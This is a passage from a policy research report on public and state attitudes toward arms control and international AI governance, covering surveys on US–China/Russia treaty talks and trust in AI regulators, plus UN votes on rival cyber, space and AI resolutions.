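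*Americans support arms control talks with Russia and China* (Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf, 2024) reports a survey of 1,000 American adults conducted between 25 September and 5 October 2023. Only 14% disagreed with negotiating a replacement for New START with Russia, and 88% supported talks with China. Support for talks with Russia ranged from 84% to 88% among Democrats, Independents and Republicans. Support for talks with China was 93% among Democrats and 84% to 85% among Republicans and Independents.

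The reasons people gave match the two sides of the calculation. Supporters most often said that fewer nuclear weapons would lower the risk of nuclear war, which concerns how bad things could get without an agreement (N). The most common argument against talks was that the rival would cheat, which concerns compliance (c). This was the leading objection for 39% when the rival was China and 29% when it was Russia. Another 22% in each case objected to rewarding China's behaviour towards Taiwan or Russia's behaviour towards Ukraine and NATO countries.

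The results were similar in Europe. Peace Research Center Prague's *New Report* covers 5,002 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, surveyed in September and October 2023. More than 85% favoured a new treaty with Russia and almost 90% favoured one with China. Most did not see Russia's conduct towards Ukraine as an obstacle to negotiating, which is striking given that the sample included Poland.

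These figures probably overstate how many people would accept an actual treaty. Agreeing that one's government should negotiate requires no sacrifice, and the questions didn't specify any treaty terms. Respondents also knew little about the subject. Only 15% of the Americans knew what New START dealt with. Smetana and colleagues warn that politicians and experts could easily change such opinions, most obviously by exploiting fear of cheating.

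The surveys also do not show that threat caused the support. Smetana and colleagues point out that Cold War polls also found that Americans favoured arms control when tensions were high, but their own survey does not include a calmer year for comparison.

The 14% is the most useful figure for the sponsor effect because it suggests that few Americans refused to deal with Russia at all. The question described an American decision to negotiate, so it did not directly measure reactions to a text written by Moscow. But if a large share of that public rejected a Russian draft, most of those who rejected it would have to be people who were willing to talk.

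### Fear of China and fear of an AI race

People's answers to surveys about AI depend heavily on which danger they have in mind. America's New Majority Project, a partisan American pollster, asked whether people preferred policies that limit rapid AI development in the United States or policies that allow it. At first, 66% wanted limits and 19% wanted rapid development. After they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, 50% still wanted limits and 33% wanted rapid development.

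This is weak evidence. The same people answered before and after, and the pollster reports no comparison group that answered twice without hearing about China. Some people may have changed their answer because the questions in between made it clear what a worried person ought to say. The poll dates from after 2022, when the White House published its blueprint for an AI bill of rights, but its exact timing matters a good deal because people have had so much to react to in this field.

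More importantly, the question was about limits that the United States would adopt alone. Such limits do not restrain China, so an American worried about falling behind would see them much like a treaty that China is certain to break. As one would expect, reminding people of Chinese competition made these limits less popular. The same reminder could make a limit on both countries more popular.

The poll question closest to that one was about compliance. Of the Americans surveyed, 74% did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with international agreements to limit AI, and only 4% trusted it a great deal. This is a low estimate of c, but a government would also need to know what people thought would happen without an agreement. In the nuclear surveys, most people still wanted talks even though fear of cheating was the leading objection.

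An older experiment had a proper comparison group. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports on a 2018 survey by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, from well before the public had used today's AI systems. All respondents read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then also read one of three short news articles, chosen at random:

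- A senior National Security Council official said that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China.
- Elon Musk warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- The article gave the same warning about war, but with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Everyone then rated two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind, even if this made the race worse. The second was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

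On average, people weakly agreed with both. The correlation between the two answers was only −0.05, so people who wanted to arm were about as likely to want cooperation as people who didn't. Like the nuclear surveys, this suggests that people can fear a rival and still be willing to cooperate with it.

The article quoting Musk warned about the race and lowered agreement with military investment by 27%, according to GovAI. The other articles changed little, and none of the articles had a clear effect on support for cooperation. The article stressing the need to stay ahead of China may have had little effect because everyone had already read about the race.

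The article quoting Hawking had surprisingly little effect, given that it too warned of catastrophic war. Readers may have responded to Musk himself, or the appeal to common humanity may have distracted them from the warning. The one clear result could also be partly due to chance, since the experiment tested several articles on two statements. It therefore doesn't establish that describing the danger of a race reliably turns people against racing.

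### Danger from the technology itself

The threat of an accidental AI disaster differs from the threat of a rival using AI as a weapon because the disaster would harm both countries. It makes unrestrained competition worse, and it also makes being cheated worse, because the rival's secret work could cause the disaster. But it gives a government no reason to trust the rival less. It might even raise c, because a rival that believes in the danger has less to gain from cheating.

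The table compares these cases. The treaty is worth 10 with full compliance throughout.

| | Chance of compliance | If the rival cheats | No deal | Value of the treaty | Treaty compared with no deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Calm relations** | 0.7 | −20 | −5 | 1 | 6 better |
| **More dangerous rival** | 0.5 | −30 | −15 | −10 | 5 better |
| **More dangerous technology** | 0.7 | −30 | −15 | −2 | 13 better |
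| **Dangerous technology that is also worth cheating for** | 0.5 | −50 | −15 | −20 | 5 worse |

In this example, the two effects of threat roughly cancel out when the rival becomes more dangerous. But the treaty's advantage more than doubles when the technology becomes more dangerous, because fear of having no deal grows while trust stays the same.

The last row describes the difficulty with AI. A system powerful enough to cause a disaster might also give whoever builds it first a large military advantage. If so, the power that makes an agreement desirable also makes cheating more tempting and being cheated more dangerous. The problem was milder with nuclear weapons once each side had thousands of them, because a few hidden bombs would have mattered much less than under the plans for abolition.

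Both governments also have to believe in the danger. If only one does, it may want a treaty that the other sees as a chance to catch up. A warning about AI from the country that is behind could look to the country ahead like an attempt to slow it down, so the rival's identity could weaken even an argument about shared danger.

Recent survey evidence gives some reason to doubt that fear of AI makes people want restraint. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people, with 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. They also rated how likely AI was to cause job losses, loss of control over people's lives,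 voter manipulation and threats to humanity's existence.

People who saw more risk were modestly more supportive of military AI, although the researchers had expected them to be less supportive. Each extra point on the seven-point risk scale went with 0.10 points more support, after allowing for other attitudes. The link with seeing AI as beneficial was much stronger, at 0.45 points of support for each extra point, and a more hawkish outlook went with 0.17 points more.

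Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people may fear AI because it is powerful, assume that other states are building it for their armies, and conclude that their own country can't go without it. This is the reasoning in the last row of the table. Another explanation they offer is that people who rate AI as risky may simply think it is important. A survey taken at one point in time isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

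The survey also measured fear of particular rivals, by asking how far people trusted China, Russia and the United States to behave responsibly in the world. Across the nine countries together, trust in none of the three had a clear relationship with support for military AI. Separate estimates for each country gave a slightly different picture:

- Trust in China had no clear relationship with support in any country, including the United States and Taiwan.
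- Less trust in Russia went with more support in Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland.
- More trust in the United States went with more support in the United States itself and in Britain.

Even the clear relationships were small. In Finland, which borders Russia, each additional point of trust in Russia was associated with 0.05 points less support. A Finn with the lowest possible trust would be only about 0.3 points more supportive on a seven-point scale than one with the highest. Jungherr and colleagues had not planned these separate comparisons, and with 27 of them, one or two could appear clear by chance.

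People can also support a weapon without opposing a treaty against it. They might want their own army to have military AI as long as a rival has it, but prefer an agreement under which neither does. The Americans who in 2018 agreed both with investing in military AI and with cooperating with China may have thought this way. To find out whether danger from the technology makes people more willing to deal with a rival, researchers would have to describe that danger to only some survey respondents, then offer everyone the same agreement.

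## Whom do publics want to write the rules for AI?

When choosing between international AI agreements, people in six large countries, including the United States and China, favour those led by the United Nations (UN). But when researchers ask Americans and Chinese whom they trust, both rank their own government first and the other country's last. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two questions are different. Nearly all the evidence comes from members of the public.

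### Choosing between AI agreements

The largest study is a conjoint experiment by the political scientists Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, in *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*. Between June and August 2024, they surveyed 45,135 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, India and China, which together account for over 75% of global investment in AI development. Respondents saw pairs of proposed agreements that varied at random on four features, picked the one they preferred and rated both.

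| Feature | Possible values |
|---|---|
| **Who leads the writing** | The UN, the United States, China, the EU, or India and Brazil |
| **Countries taking part, out of 195** | 40, 80, 120 or 160 |
| **Enforcement** | None, domestic, multilateral or global |
| **Focus** | User data, job displacement, discrimination, misinformation, autonomous weapons, or AI risk in general |

A respondent might have to choose between a Chinese-led agreement on weapons with 160 members and an American-led one on misinformation with 40. We can't tell from that one choice whether the leader mattered, because the agreements also differ in subject and membership. Over many thousands of pairs, however, the Chinese-led agreements have the same mix of members, enforcement and subjects as the American-led ones, so if people choose them less often, the leader must be the reason. In the earlier notation, the experiment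 averages A(t, s) over the same set of terms for every sponsor.

The usual measure is the marginal mean, the share of agreements with a given feature that people chose. The average is 0.5, because people choose one agreement from each pair. The measure slightly understates how much people care about the leader. With five leaders drawn at random, about one pair in five has the same leader on both sides, and half of those agreements are chosen whatever people think of the leader. If people chose Chinese-led agreements 40% of the time when the other agreement had a different leader, the marginal mean would be 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.42.

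Gallego and colleagues report that respondents preferred UN leadership across the countries. They have published the estimates for each country only as charts in a set of slides, and no later paper with the numbers appears to exist. They don't say in words how the other leaders ranked. Their experiment is the best suited to measuring how much Chinese leadership lowers Americans' support for an AI agreement, or American leadership lowers Chinese people's support, but it has not yet produced a number for either.

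The scale labels on the charts run from 0.45 to 0.55 for both the American and Chinese samples, so the marginal means probably all lie between 0.40 and 0.60. The gap between the most and least popular leader would then be under 20 points in each country, and perhaps well under. That is compatible with the older attribution experiments, which suggest that a rival's name has an effect of 10 to 20 points.

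Sampling error is probably small. Each respondent seems to have rated six proposals. If the six national samples were of similar size, each leader's estimate in each country rests on about 9,000 ratings, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. An experiment this large can detect weaker preferences than the survey of 450 Israelis about the Geneva Accords could.

It is less clear why people favour the UN. Gallego and colleagues suggest that people may suspect the United States and China of acting in their own interest, and may associate the UN with principles or with less powerful countries. People might also expect more countries to join a UN-led agreement, but that can't be the whole explanation, because each proposal stated the number of members separately. They could still have assumed that those members would comply more willingly, or that both the United States and China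 would be among them. As in the attribution experiments, the measured effect of the leader includes the effect of any such assumptions.

In the pooled results, people most strongly preferred broad participation. They also favoured some form of enforcement and, surprisingly, agreements about user data. When asked directly about the risks of AI, respondents mentioned weapons and job losses most, and Gallego and colleagues are unsure why these answers differed from their choices of agreement. People's direct answers about leaders may also be a poor guide to which agreement they would choose.

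### Trust in one's own government and in the rival's

The most directly relevant evidence comes from parallel surveys in the United States and China by the political scientist Xiaojun Li. Li (2026), in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, found that respondents in both countries trusted their own government most and the rival's least, with the European Union, technology firms and research institutes in between. Li (2025), in *Public Trust Toward Global AI Governance in Geopolitical Rivals*, describes this as trust to lead global AI governance efforts, so the question was about leadership as well as competence.

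In Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025), 44% of Americans surveyed trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, 43% trusted the EU and 13% trusted China. People can therefore trust their own government only slightly more than a friendly one, but much more than a rival. Pew's question differs slightly from Li's, since someone could trust a government to regulate AI at home without wanting it to write rules for everyone. Pew did not survey people in China.

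Trust in one's own government also depends on who is running it. In the Pew survey, 54% of Republicans and Republican leaners trusted the United States to regulate AI, compared with 36% of Democrats and Democratic leaners. Israeli hawks likewise marked down a plan from their own dovish government. National loyalty can't explain the result in Greece, where only 22% trusted their own country to regulate AI, according to Pew Research Center's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*, while around 40% trusted the EU.

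Outside the United States and China, trust in the same sponsor varies by country. Only 7% of Japanese adults trusted China to regulate AI, but in Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia more people trusted it than did not. At least 60% of adults in India, Israel, Kenya and Nigeria trusted the United States, while most of the European publics did not. Across all 25 countries, the median share who trusted each to regulate AI was 53% for the EU, 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Pew interviewed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025).

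Much of this trust probably has little to do with AI. In Turkey, 57% of people who viewed the United States favourably trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those who viewed it unfavourably. The figures for China were 55% and 21%. People who dislike a country may carry that dislike over to its AI rules, in which case better rules would do little to change their minds.

Li is more hopeful and suggests that stressing shared benefits might help to bridge the gap. In both the American and Chinese surveys, people who thought AI was good for society and supported international cooperation had more trust in a wide range of actors, including the rival. But a survey can't show that persuading people of AI's benefits would make them trust a rival, and the gap may not narrow if trust in both governments rises. If an American's trust in Washington goes from 7 to 8 out of 10 and their trust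 in Beijing from 3 to 4, the gap stays at 4 points. The increase could still matter if an agreement only needs trust in the rival to reach some minimum.

A person can also trust their own government most and still prefer a UN-led agreement. An international agreement has to work for other countries too, and an American may expect China to comply better with a UN text than with an American one. Israelis who preferred the Geneva Accords when the Israeli and Palestinian publics took the same view of them seem to have reasoned similarly.

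### When a Chinese or American official heads an international body

The UN's appeal may depend on people believing that no great power controls it. Arias and Hulvey (2024), in *China's Leadership of IOs* (international organisations), tested this idea in a survey experiment with 533 Brazilians and 537 French people. Respondents read about the election of a new head of a UN agency, who was randomly described as Swiss, Chinese or American, and then answered questions about how legitimate they thought the UN was.

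A Chinese head lowered the UN's perceived legitimacy by about 9 percentage points compared with a Swiss head. An American head lowered it by about 5 points, though this drop was not statistically significant among Brazilians alone. Arias and Hulvey had expected an American head to make little difference, reasoning that people already know what the United States wants and that international organisations broadly fit Western preferences.

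French respondents saw China as more of a threat than Brazilian respondents did (3.25 against 2.22 on a five-point scale). If fear of China were the main cause, the Chinese head should have produced a much larger drop in France than in Brazil, but the drops were about 10 and 7 points. Arias and Hulvey think the French drop was larger because the French started with a better opinion of the UN. They take the results as a sign that people worry about any great power capturing an institution.

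French respondents who read about a Chinese head were about 6 points more likely to trust China. A state that leads an AI initiative through the UN might therefore improve its own image while making the initiative look less legitimate, and it could consider that a worthwhile trade.

Arias and Hulvey also looked for evidence that agency heads favour their home country's partners. They recruited 200 staff of international organisations through LinkedIn, told them that their agency's head was Swiss, Chinese or American, and asked them to choose between development projects. The head's nationality had no significant effect on their choices. Records of 12,481 projects at 11 UN agencies between 1988 and 2022 also showed little sign that a Chinese head steered projects towards China's partners or away from its rivals.

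On this evidence, the public was more suspicious of a Chinese agency head than the agencies' record justified. Suspicion of a Chinese-sponsored AI treaty might be more reasonable, because a treaty's sponsor writes the first draft of the rules, while an agency head works within rules that member states have already set.

### Wanting to lead and wanting shared control

Most Americans want their country to lead in AI, but many would not give the federal government control of it. For *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) surveyed 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025 for RAND, a research organisation. On a ten-point scale, 72% rated the importance of the United States being the world leader in AI at 6 or higher, and the same share rated their concern about China becoming the leader at 6 or higher.

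Sargent and colleagues also asked whom people would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI systems. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who chose an option, more than half picked either a multinational partnership or a public–private one, ahead of the US government, private firms and a foreign government.

This is weaker support for international control than it sounds. A public–private partnership could be entirely American, and respondents weren't told who would belong to the multinational one. Someone who imagined the United States and its allies running advanced AI together might object strongly if China joined. Operating an AI system is also a different job from writing the rules for it.

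The survey shows that national ambition and support for shared control can go together. For each extra point of importance respondents gave to American leadership, their odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" were 18% higher, and their odds of choosing the US government were 26% higher. The respondents who agreed in 2018 with both investing in military AI and cooperating with China held a similar combination of aims.

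Each extra point of worry about China was associated with 14% higher odds of choosing the US government and 11% higher odds of choosing private firms, again compared with "none of the above", but had no clear relationship with choosing a multinational partnership. Sargent and colleagues nevertheless think that tensions with China may have to ease before Americans accept governance by non-American institutions.

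Opinions about world leadership in general are similar, at least among Americans. In the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Values Global Leadership More than Americans Do*, 66% of Americans surveyed in 2023 wanted their country to share leadership, and 22% wanted it to be dominant. The Chinese public was more divided, with 48% wanting China to share leadership and 41% wanting it to be dominant.

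### National rules or international ones

Respondents in the six-country experiment had to choose between two international agreements, so they could not express a preference for national rules. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, offered both national and international proposals to 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The proposals also varied in whether they aimed at safety or innovation and whether governments or technology firms developed them. None named a state as its sponsor.

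Across all seven countries, aiming at safety rather than innovation made a proposal 12 points more likely to win. International rules had only about a 3-point advantage over national ones, which came from Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. The Chinese sample preferred national rules, and the American sample had no clear preference.

Neither public favoured international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this with research on trade and the environment, which finds that people's preferences follow their country's competitive position. People in a country that leads in AI may feel that international rules would give away an advantage, while people elsewhere may see such rules as their only way to influence the leaders. In the pooled results, people preferred international rules more strongly for AI in warfare than for AI in policing or the workplace.

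The two experiments are compatible. A Chinese respondent might want China to make its own rules but prefer the UN to lead any international agreement, so preferring UN leadership doesn't mean wanting international rules. But national and international proposals both scored above the midpoint of a seven-point scale in the pooled results, so people who preferred one didn't necessarily oppose the other.

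Officials might see the matter differently, but this survey provides only weak evidence about them. Respondents with high education, high income and a managerial or professional job did not differ significantly from everyone else in their preference between national and international rules, though most such people have no part in foreign policy.

### What the answers mean for governments

Gallego and colleagues think public opinion may play a minor role in global AI governance, though it could become a constraint where distrust and nationalism are growing.

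According to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. China endorsed multilateral oversight. Three months later, Lundgren and Tallberg found that Americans were split between national and international rules and Chinese respondents preferred national ones, so neither government's position matched the views of its public.

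The surveys are more useful for judging how hard a proposal would be to defend at home. An American president who signed a Chinese-drafted agreement would have to defend the work of a government that 13% of Americans trust to regulate AI. A UN-led text with the same commitments would probably be easier to defend, unless opponents could portray China as controlling it. But many respondents to the RAND survey chose "none of the above", which suggests that many Americans haven't settled on an answer, and a president who argued for an agreement might win some of them over.

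The Chinese answers need more caution, because people in an authoritarian state may hesitate to criticise their government to a polling firm. In China, the obvious safe answer to Li's question was to trust Beijing and distrust Washington. In a conjoint experiment, no single choice reveals someone's opinion of China's leadership, because a person who passes over a Chinese-led agreement might be objecting to its enforcement or its subject. But the UN was still a safe choice, since the Chinese government puts the UN at the centre of its plans for global governance.

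Lundgren and Tallberg found that Chinese respondents rated every kind of proposal higher than people elsewhere did, which they attribute to survey-answering habits. Chinese answers on whether AI needs regulation also varied the least, with a standard deviation of 1.00 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.59 in the United States. The narrow spread could reflect caution or real agreement. It probably doesn't reflect carelessness, because 69% of the Chinese sample passed a demanding attention check, versus 57% of the American sample.

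The Chinese preference for national rules is harder to explain as caution. Beijing had endorsed multilateral oversight at the Security Council three months earlier, so a respondent trying to repeat the official position would have had reason to choose international rules.

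## What happens when rival states put competing texts to the United Nations?

Rival states put competing drafts on cyberspace to a vote in 2018, and did the same with drafts on weapons in space in 2024. Many governments voted for both sides' texts, and most refusals to support a text followed alliances. A third pair, on AI, passed without a vote in 2024. All this evidence concerns how states behave, and the drafts in each pair were similar but not identical.

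### State conduct in cyberspace, 2018

In the autumn of 2018, Russia and the United States each brought a draft on how states should behave in cyberspace to the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and security. Both drafts built on reports by groups of governmental experts from a limited number of countries. In 2013 and 2015 these groups had agreed that international law applies in cyberspace and proposed voluntary norms, such as that states should not knowingly let others launch cyberattacks from their territory.

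| | Russian draft | American draft |
|---|---|---|
| **Norms** | Welcomes a list of norms drawn from the experts' reports | Calls on states to be guided by the reports themselves |
| **Who continues the work** | A working group open to every member state | A new group of experts, chosen for fair geographical balance |
| **Task from 2019** | Develop the rules further, by consensus | Study threats and possible cooperation, including norms |

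The committee approved both drafts on 8 November, the Russian one by 109 votes to 45 and the American one by 139 to 11. The state-by-state record in the UN General Assembly's *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2018) gives these combinations for the 193 members:

| | For the American draft | Abstained | Against | No recorded vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **For the Russian draft** | 81 | 11 | 11 | 6 |
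| **Abstained** | 9 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| **Against** | 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **No recorded vote** | 4 | 0 | 0 | 19 |

The largest group, 81 states, voted for both drafts. Another 58 supported only the American draft and 28 only the Russian one. Every state that opposed one draft voted for the other. The totals changed little when the full UN General Assembly voted in December. It adopted the Russian text by 119 to 46, with 14 abstentions, and the American text, *Advancing responsible State behaviour in cyberspace in the context of international security* (2018), by 138 to 12, with 16 abstentions.

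Alliances predict the votes against the Russian draft very well. In the committee, 28 of NATO's 29 members voted against it, and Turkey abstained. All 28 members of the European Union also voted against it. But American allies in Asia were divided. Japan voted against the draft, South Korea abstained, and the Philippines and Thailand voted for it.

Russia's partners were much less united against the American draft. Three of Russia's five allies in the Collective Security Treaty Organization (Armenia, Kazakhstan and Tajikistan) voted for it, Belarus abstained, and Kyrgyzstan has no recorded vote. Forty-two of the American draft's 51 sponsors voted against the Russian draft, while only 10 of the Russian draft's 34 sponsors voted against the American one. Five states (the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Guinea, Malawi, Samoa and Sierra Leone) sponsored both drafts.

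A vote that splits along alliance lines does not show that the sponsor's identity affected the result, because allies often agree about policy as well as about their rivals. New America's *Breaking Down the Vote on Russia's New Cybercrime Resolution at the UN* (2018) examined the vote on a different Russian text, which passed that November by 85 to 55 with 29 abstentions. Every country that the think tank had already classed as favouring a global and open internet voted no, but those governments might have rejected the same text from any sponsor.

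### How much the wording of the cyber drafts could explain

The United Nations' *First Committee Approves 27 Texts, Including 2 Proposing New Groups* summarises several governments' objections to the Russian text. Austria, speaking for the European Union, said that the text put too much emphasis on state sovereignty and could help governments control what their citizens see online. The draft's preamble did affirm that states have a right and duty to combat "false or distorted news" that could count as interference in other states' affairs, and a government that censors its press could find this useful.

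Another clause said that accusations against states should be substantiated, and that tracing a cyberattack to a state's territory might not be enough to blame that state. The experts' 2015 report, which the American expert had accepted, contained almost the same words. But Western governments had accused Russia of several such attacks, so they had reason to think that Moscow had chosen the clause for its own benefit. The United States complained that Russia had "cherry-picked" from the reports, and a fair sentence can become one-sided when a drafter takes it out of a long report without the surrounding sentences.

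The history of the Russian text is better evidence that the wording mattered. Russia had introduced resolutions under the same title since 1998. Canada's delegate said that his country had supported earlier versions but that Russia had completely transformed this one. Russia's sponsorship had evidently not stopped Canada from supporting the earlier versions. But distrust of Russia had grown since 2014, so Canada might have read even the old text less generously in 2018.

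The American delegate said that his draft mirrored the earlier consensus resolutions, with a few small changes. If so, Russia voted against a text close to its own old one. This looks like reactive devaluation, but Russia also had a reason to want something new. According to the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, disagreements among members had stalled the earlier work by a small group of experts. Russia's delegate wanted to replace "club agreements" with talks open to every state. The two drafts therefore differed on who could take part, and Algeria, Belarus and Venezuela said they preferred Russia's because it included every state.

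Some delegates objected to the sponsor. Russia's representative said the American draft reflected the narrow interests of Western countries, especially the United States. Iran's representative said that the United States and Israel had carried out cyberattacks on Iranian infrastructure and that the draft was a cover for their behaviour. American officials rarely gave such reasons in the private Cold War records. But delegates at the United Nations speak partly for an audience. Iran's representative also complained that the new expert group would have the same mandate and selective membership as previous ones.

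Japan and India are the closest to a matched comparison, because both liked the proposed open working group and disliked some of the Russian draft's wording. Japan, an American ally, voted against the draft, while India, which has no such alliance and has long bought Russian weapons, voted for it. Alignment may explain why they voted differently despite similar stated views. Japan might also have disliked the wording much more than India did, but neither delegate said how serious the problem was.

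Most of the states that explained their votes for both drafts gave practical reasons. Indonesia, Malaysia and Bangladesh thought the two groups could complement each other, and Singapore said both sponsors had amended their drafts during negotiations to take in other views. A government that considers cyber security urgent and wants to offend neither Washington nor Moscow also has an obvious reason to vote for both. The 81 votes show that neither sponsor's name was enough to make those governments refuse, but they don't prove that the governments thought the texts equally good.

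A year later the UN General Assembly's *Advancing responsible State behaviour in cyberspace* (2019) passed by 163 votes to 10, with 6 abstentions. It received 25 more votes in favour than the American text had in 2018. By then the Assembly had set up both groups, so voting for the American text no longer looked like choosing one format over the other.

### Weapons in space, 2024

The second pair of drafts went to the Security Council, where a resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and any of the five permanent members can veto it. In February 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites. The United States and Japan then drafted a resolution on weapons of mass destruction in space.

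Their draft would have had the Council reaffirm the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which bans states from placing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in space. It would also have called on states not to develop such weapons for use in orbit. The Arms Control Association's *States Should Affirm Support for Outer Space Treaty Despite Russian Veto* points out that the draft did not single out Russia.

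Russia and China proposed an amendment that would have extended the draft resolution's call to weapons of every kind. The Council's rules require it to vote on amendments first, according to Security Council Report's *Vote on Draft Resolution on Weapons of Mass Destruction in Outer Space* (2024). On 24 April, seven members voted for the amendment, seven voted against and one abstained, so it failed. The Council then voted on the original draft. Thirteen members supported it, China abstained and Russia vetoed it, according to UN News' *Russia vetoes Security Council draft resolution on a weapon-free outer space* (2024).

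The amendment received seven votes, including those of Russia and China, which had proposed it. Russia and China were also the only members that did not vote for the original American and Japanese draft, so the amendment's other five supporters must have voted for both texts. Eight members supported only the draft.

Russia submitted its own draft in May, again asking states to keep all weapons out of space. The Council rejected it on 20 May by another vote of seven to seven, with Switzerland abstaining. The seven opponents were the United States, five of its allies (Britain, France, Japan, Slovenia and South Korea) and Malta, an EU member. Algeria, Ecuador, Guyana, Mozambique and Sierra Leone joined Russia and China in support.

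The split again followed alignment, but the terms also differed substantially. A ban on nuclear weapons in orbit covers a fairly clear category, while a ban on all weapons in space requires states to agree on what a weapon is. A satellite built to repair another satellite could also disable it, and inspectors would have trouble telling the two purposes apart. A government could reasonably support the narrow ban and reject the wide one, whoever had drafted them.

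Russia's veto is harder to explain by the draft's terms, since the treaty already bound Russia. President Putin said that Moscow had no intention of putting nuclear weapons in space. If that was true, the American draft would have restricted Russia very little. But if Russia was developing the weapon, as the United States claimed, the clause against development would have been a serious constraint. An outsider can't measure how American sponsorship affected Russia's vote without knowing whether Russia was developing the weapon.

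Russia had other reasons to object even if there was no weapon. Its ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, called the draft "absurd and politicized", according to PBS. He also argued that its sponsors wanted to hide their lack of interest in keeping all weapons out of space, the Arms Control Association reported. The draft did not name Russia, but it came two months after the American accusation, and a Russian vote for it could have looked like a response. A vote for the same text would not have looked that way if Switzerland had proposed it a few years earlier.

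China's abstention fits this explanation. Like Russia, China regards the United States as a rival and had just lost the vote on the amendment, but the United States had not accused China of building the weapon. Alternatively, China may have seen no need for a second veto, since Russia's was enough.

Co-sponsorship also indicates how much support the draft had. In a statement after the veto, the Permanent Mission of Japan to the United Nations (2024) put the number of co-sponsors at 65, about a third of the United Nations' members but far fewer than either AI resolution attracted that year.

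### Artificial intelligence, 2024

The American AI resolution of March 2024 and the Chinese one that July covered different subjects, so they competed less directly than the cyber or space drafts.

| | American text, 21 March | Chinese text, 1 July |
|---|---|---|
| **Main aim** | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Helping countries, especially poorer ones, build their own AI capacity |
| **What it asks of states** | Protect human rights when designing and using AI, develop rules, and help poorer countries benefit | Cooperate on capacity-building and maintain an open, non-discriminatory business environment |
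| **Co-sponsors** | More than 120 | More than 140 |
| **Adoption** | Without a vote | Without a vote |

With no votes to compare, co-sponsorship is the best evidence of which states supported each text. UN DESA's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* counts more than 120 other member states behind the American text. ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* gives more than 140 sponsors for the Chinese one. The UN has 193 members, so at least 67 must have sponsored both (120 + 140 − 193). The true number is probably much higher, because 67 is the smallest possible overlap.

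China co-sponsored the American text, but it is less clear whether the United States co-sponsored the Chinese one. The United States supported the Chinese text, and Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the United Nations, thanked it for its positive role in the process. The United States was not among the first co-sponsors listed on the 25 June draft in the UN General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* (2024), but it may have joined before the adoption, as most of the eventual sponsors did.

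That first list closely followed political alignment. It contained no NATO or EU member, and at least 14 of the states on it, including Cuba, Iran and Venezuela, had also sponsored Russia's cyber draft in 2018. Support then spread to more than 140 states within a week. Support would therefore look like that of a bloc or near-universal, depending on whether a researcher looked only at the first sponsors or only at the adoption. Early sponsors are often the states that a drafter approaches first, so the list may reflect China's diplomatic contacts more than which states liked the text.

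### Why nobody forced a vote on the AI texts

The table below compares support for the rival texts in each pair. For outer space, it uses the April votes on the Russian-Chinese amendment and the US-Japanese draft.

| | Both | Only the American-backed text | Only the rival's text | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cyberspace (committee votes)** | 81 | 58 | 28 | 26, of which 19 have no recorded vote |
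| **Space (April votes)** | 5 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| **AI (co-sponsors)** | At least 67 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Both AI resolutions were non-binding, as Fortune (2024) noted, so a government could accept a rival's text without changing its own laws. The Chinese text called for a non-discriminatory business environment, which was hard to reconcile with American controls on chip exports. On the day the Assembly adopted it, Fu also criticised a proposed American rule restricting investment in Chinese AI. Washington could support the resolution without giving up either policy.

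But the cyber resolutions split the committee even though they were also non-binding. Unlike the AI texts, they would set up two groups to work on the same problem, so a vote for either resolution could look like a vote on who would write future rules. China's delegate wondered aloud whether countries that had opposed the Russian draft would get "tickets" to take part in its working group.

The AI texts also avoided military uses. The American one was explicitly limited to non-military AI, and the Chinese one dealt with capacity-building, which is mostly about training, infrastructure and access to technology. Neither government had to reveal or give up a weapon. The space drafts, by contrast, dealt with a weapon that one rival accused the other of building. Competing drafts on military AI would be a much harder test of whether the United States and China would accept each other's texts.

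Both sponsors negotiated before adoption. The American text took months of talks, according to MIA's *UN General Assembly passes first artificial intelligence resolution* (2024), and China held four rounds of consultations, according to *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024) by Xinhua, its state news agency. Such talks can remove wording that another government would refuse. They also let other governments shape the text before they judge it, so it is less purely the sponsor's. Talks don't always succeed. Russia said that it had deleted wording from its cyber draft and that Western governments still showed no flexibility.

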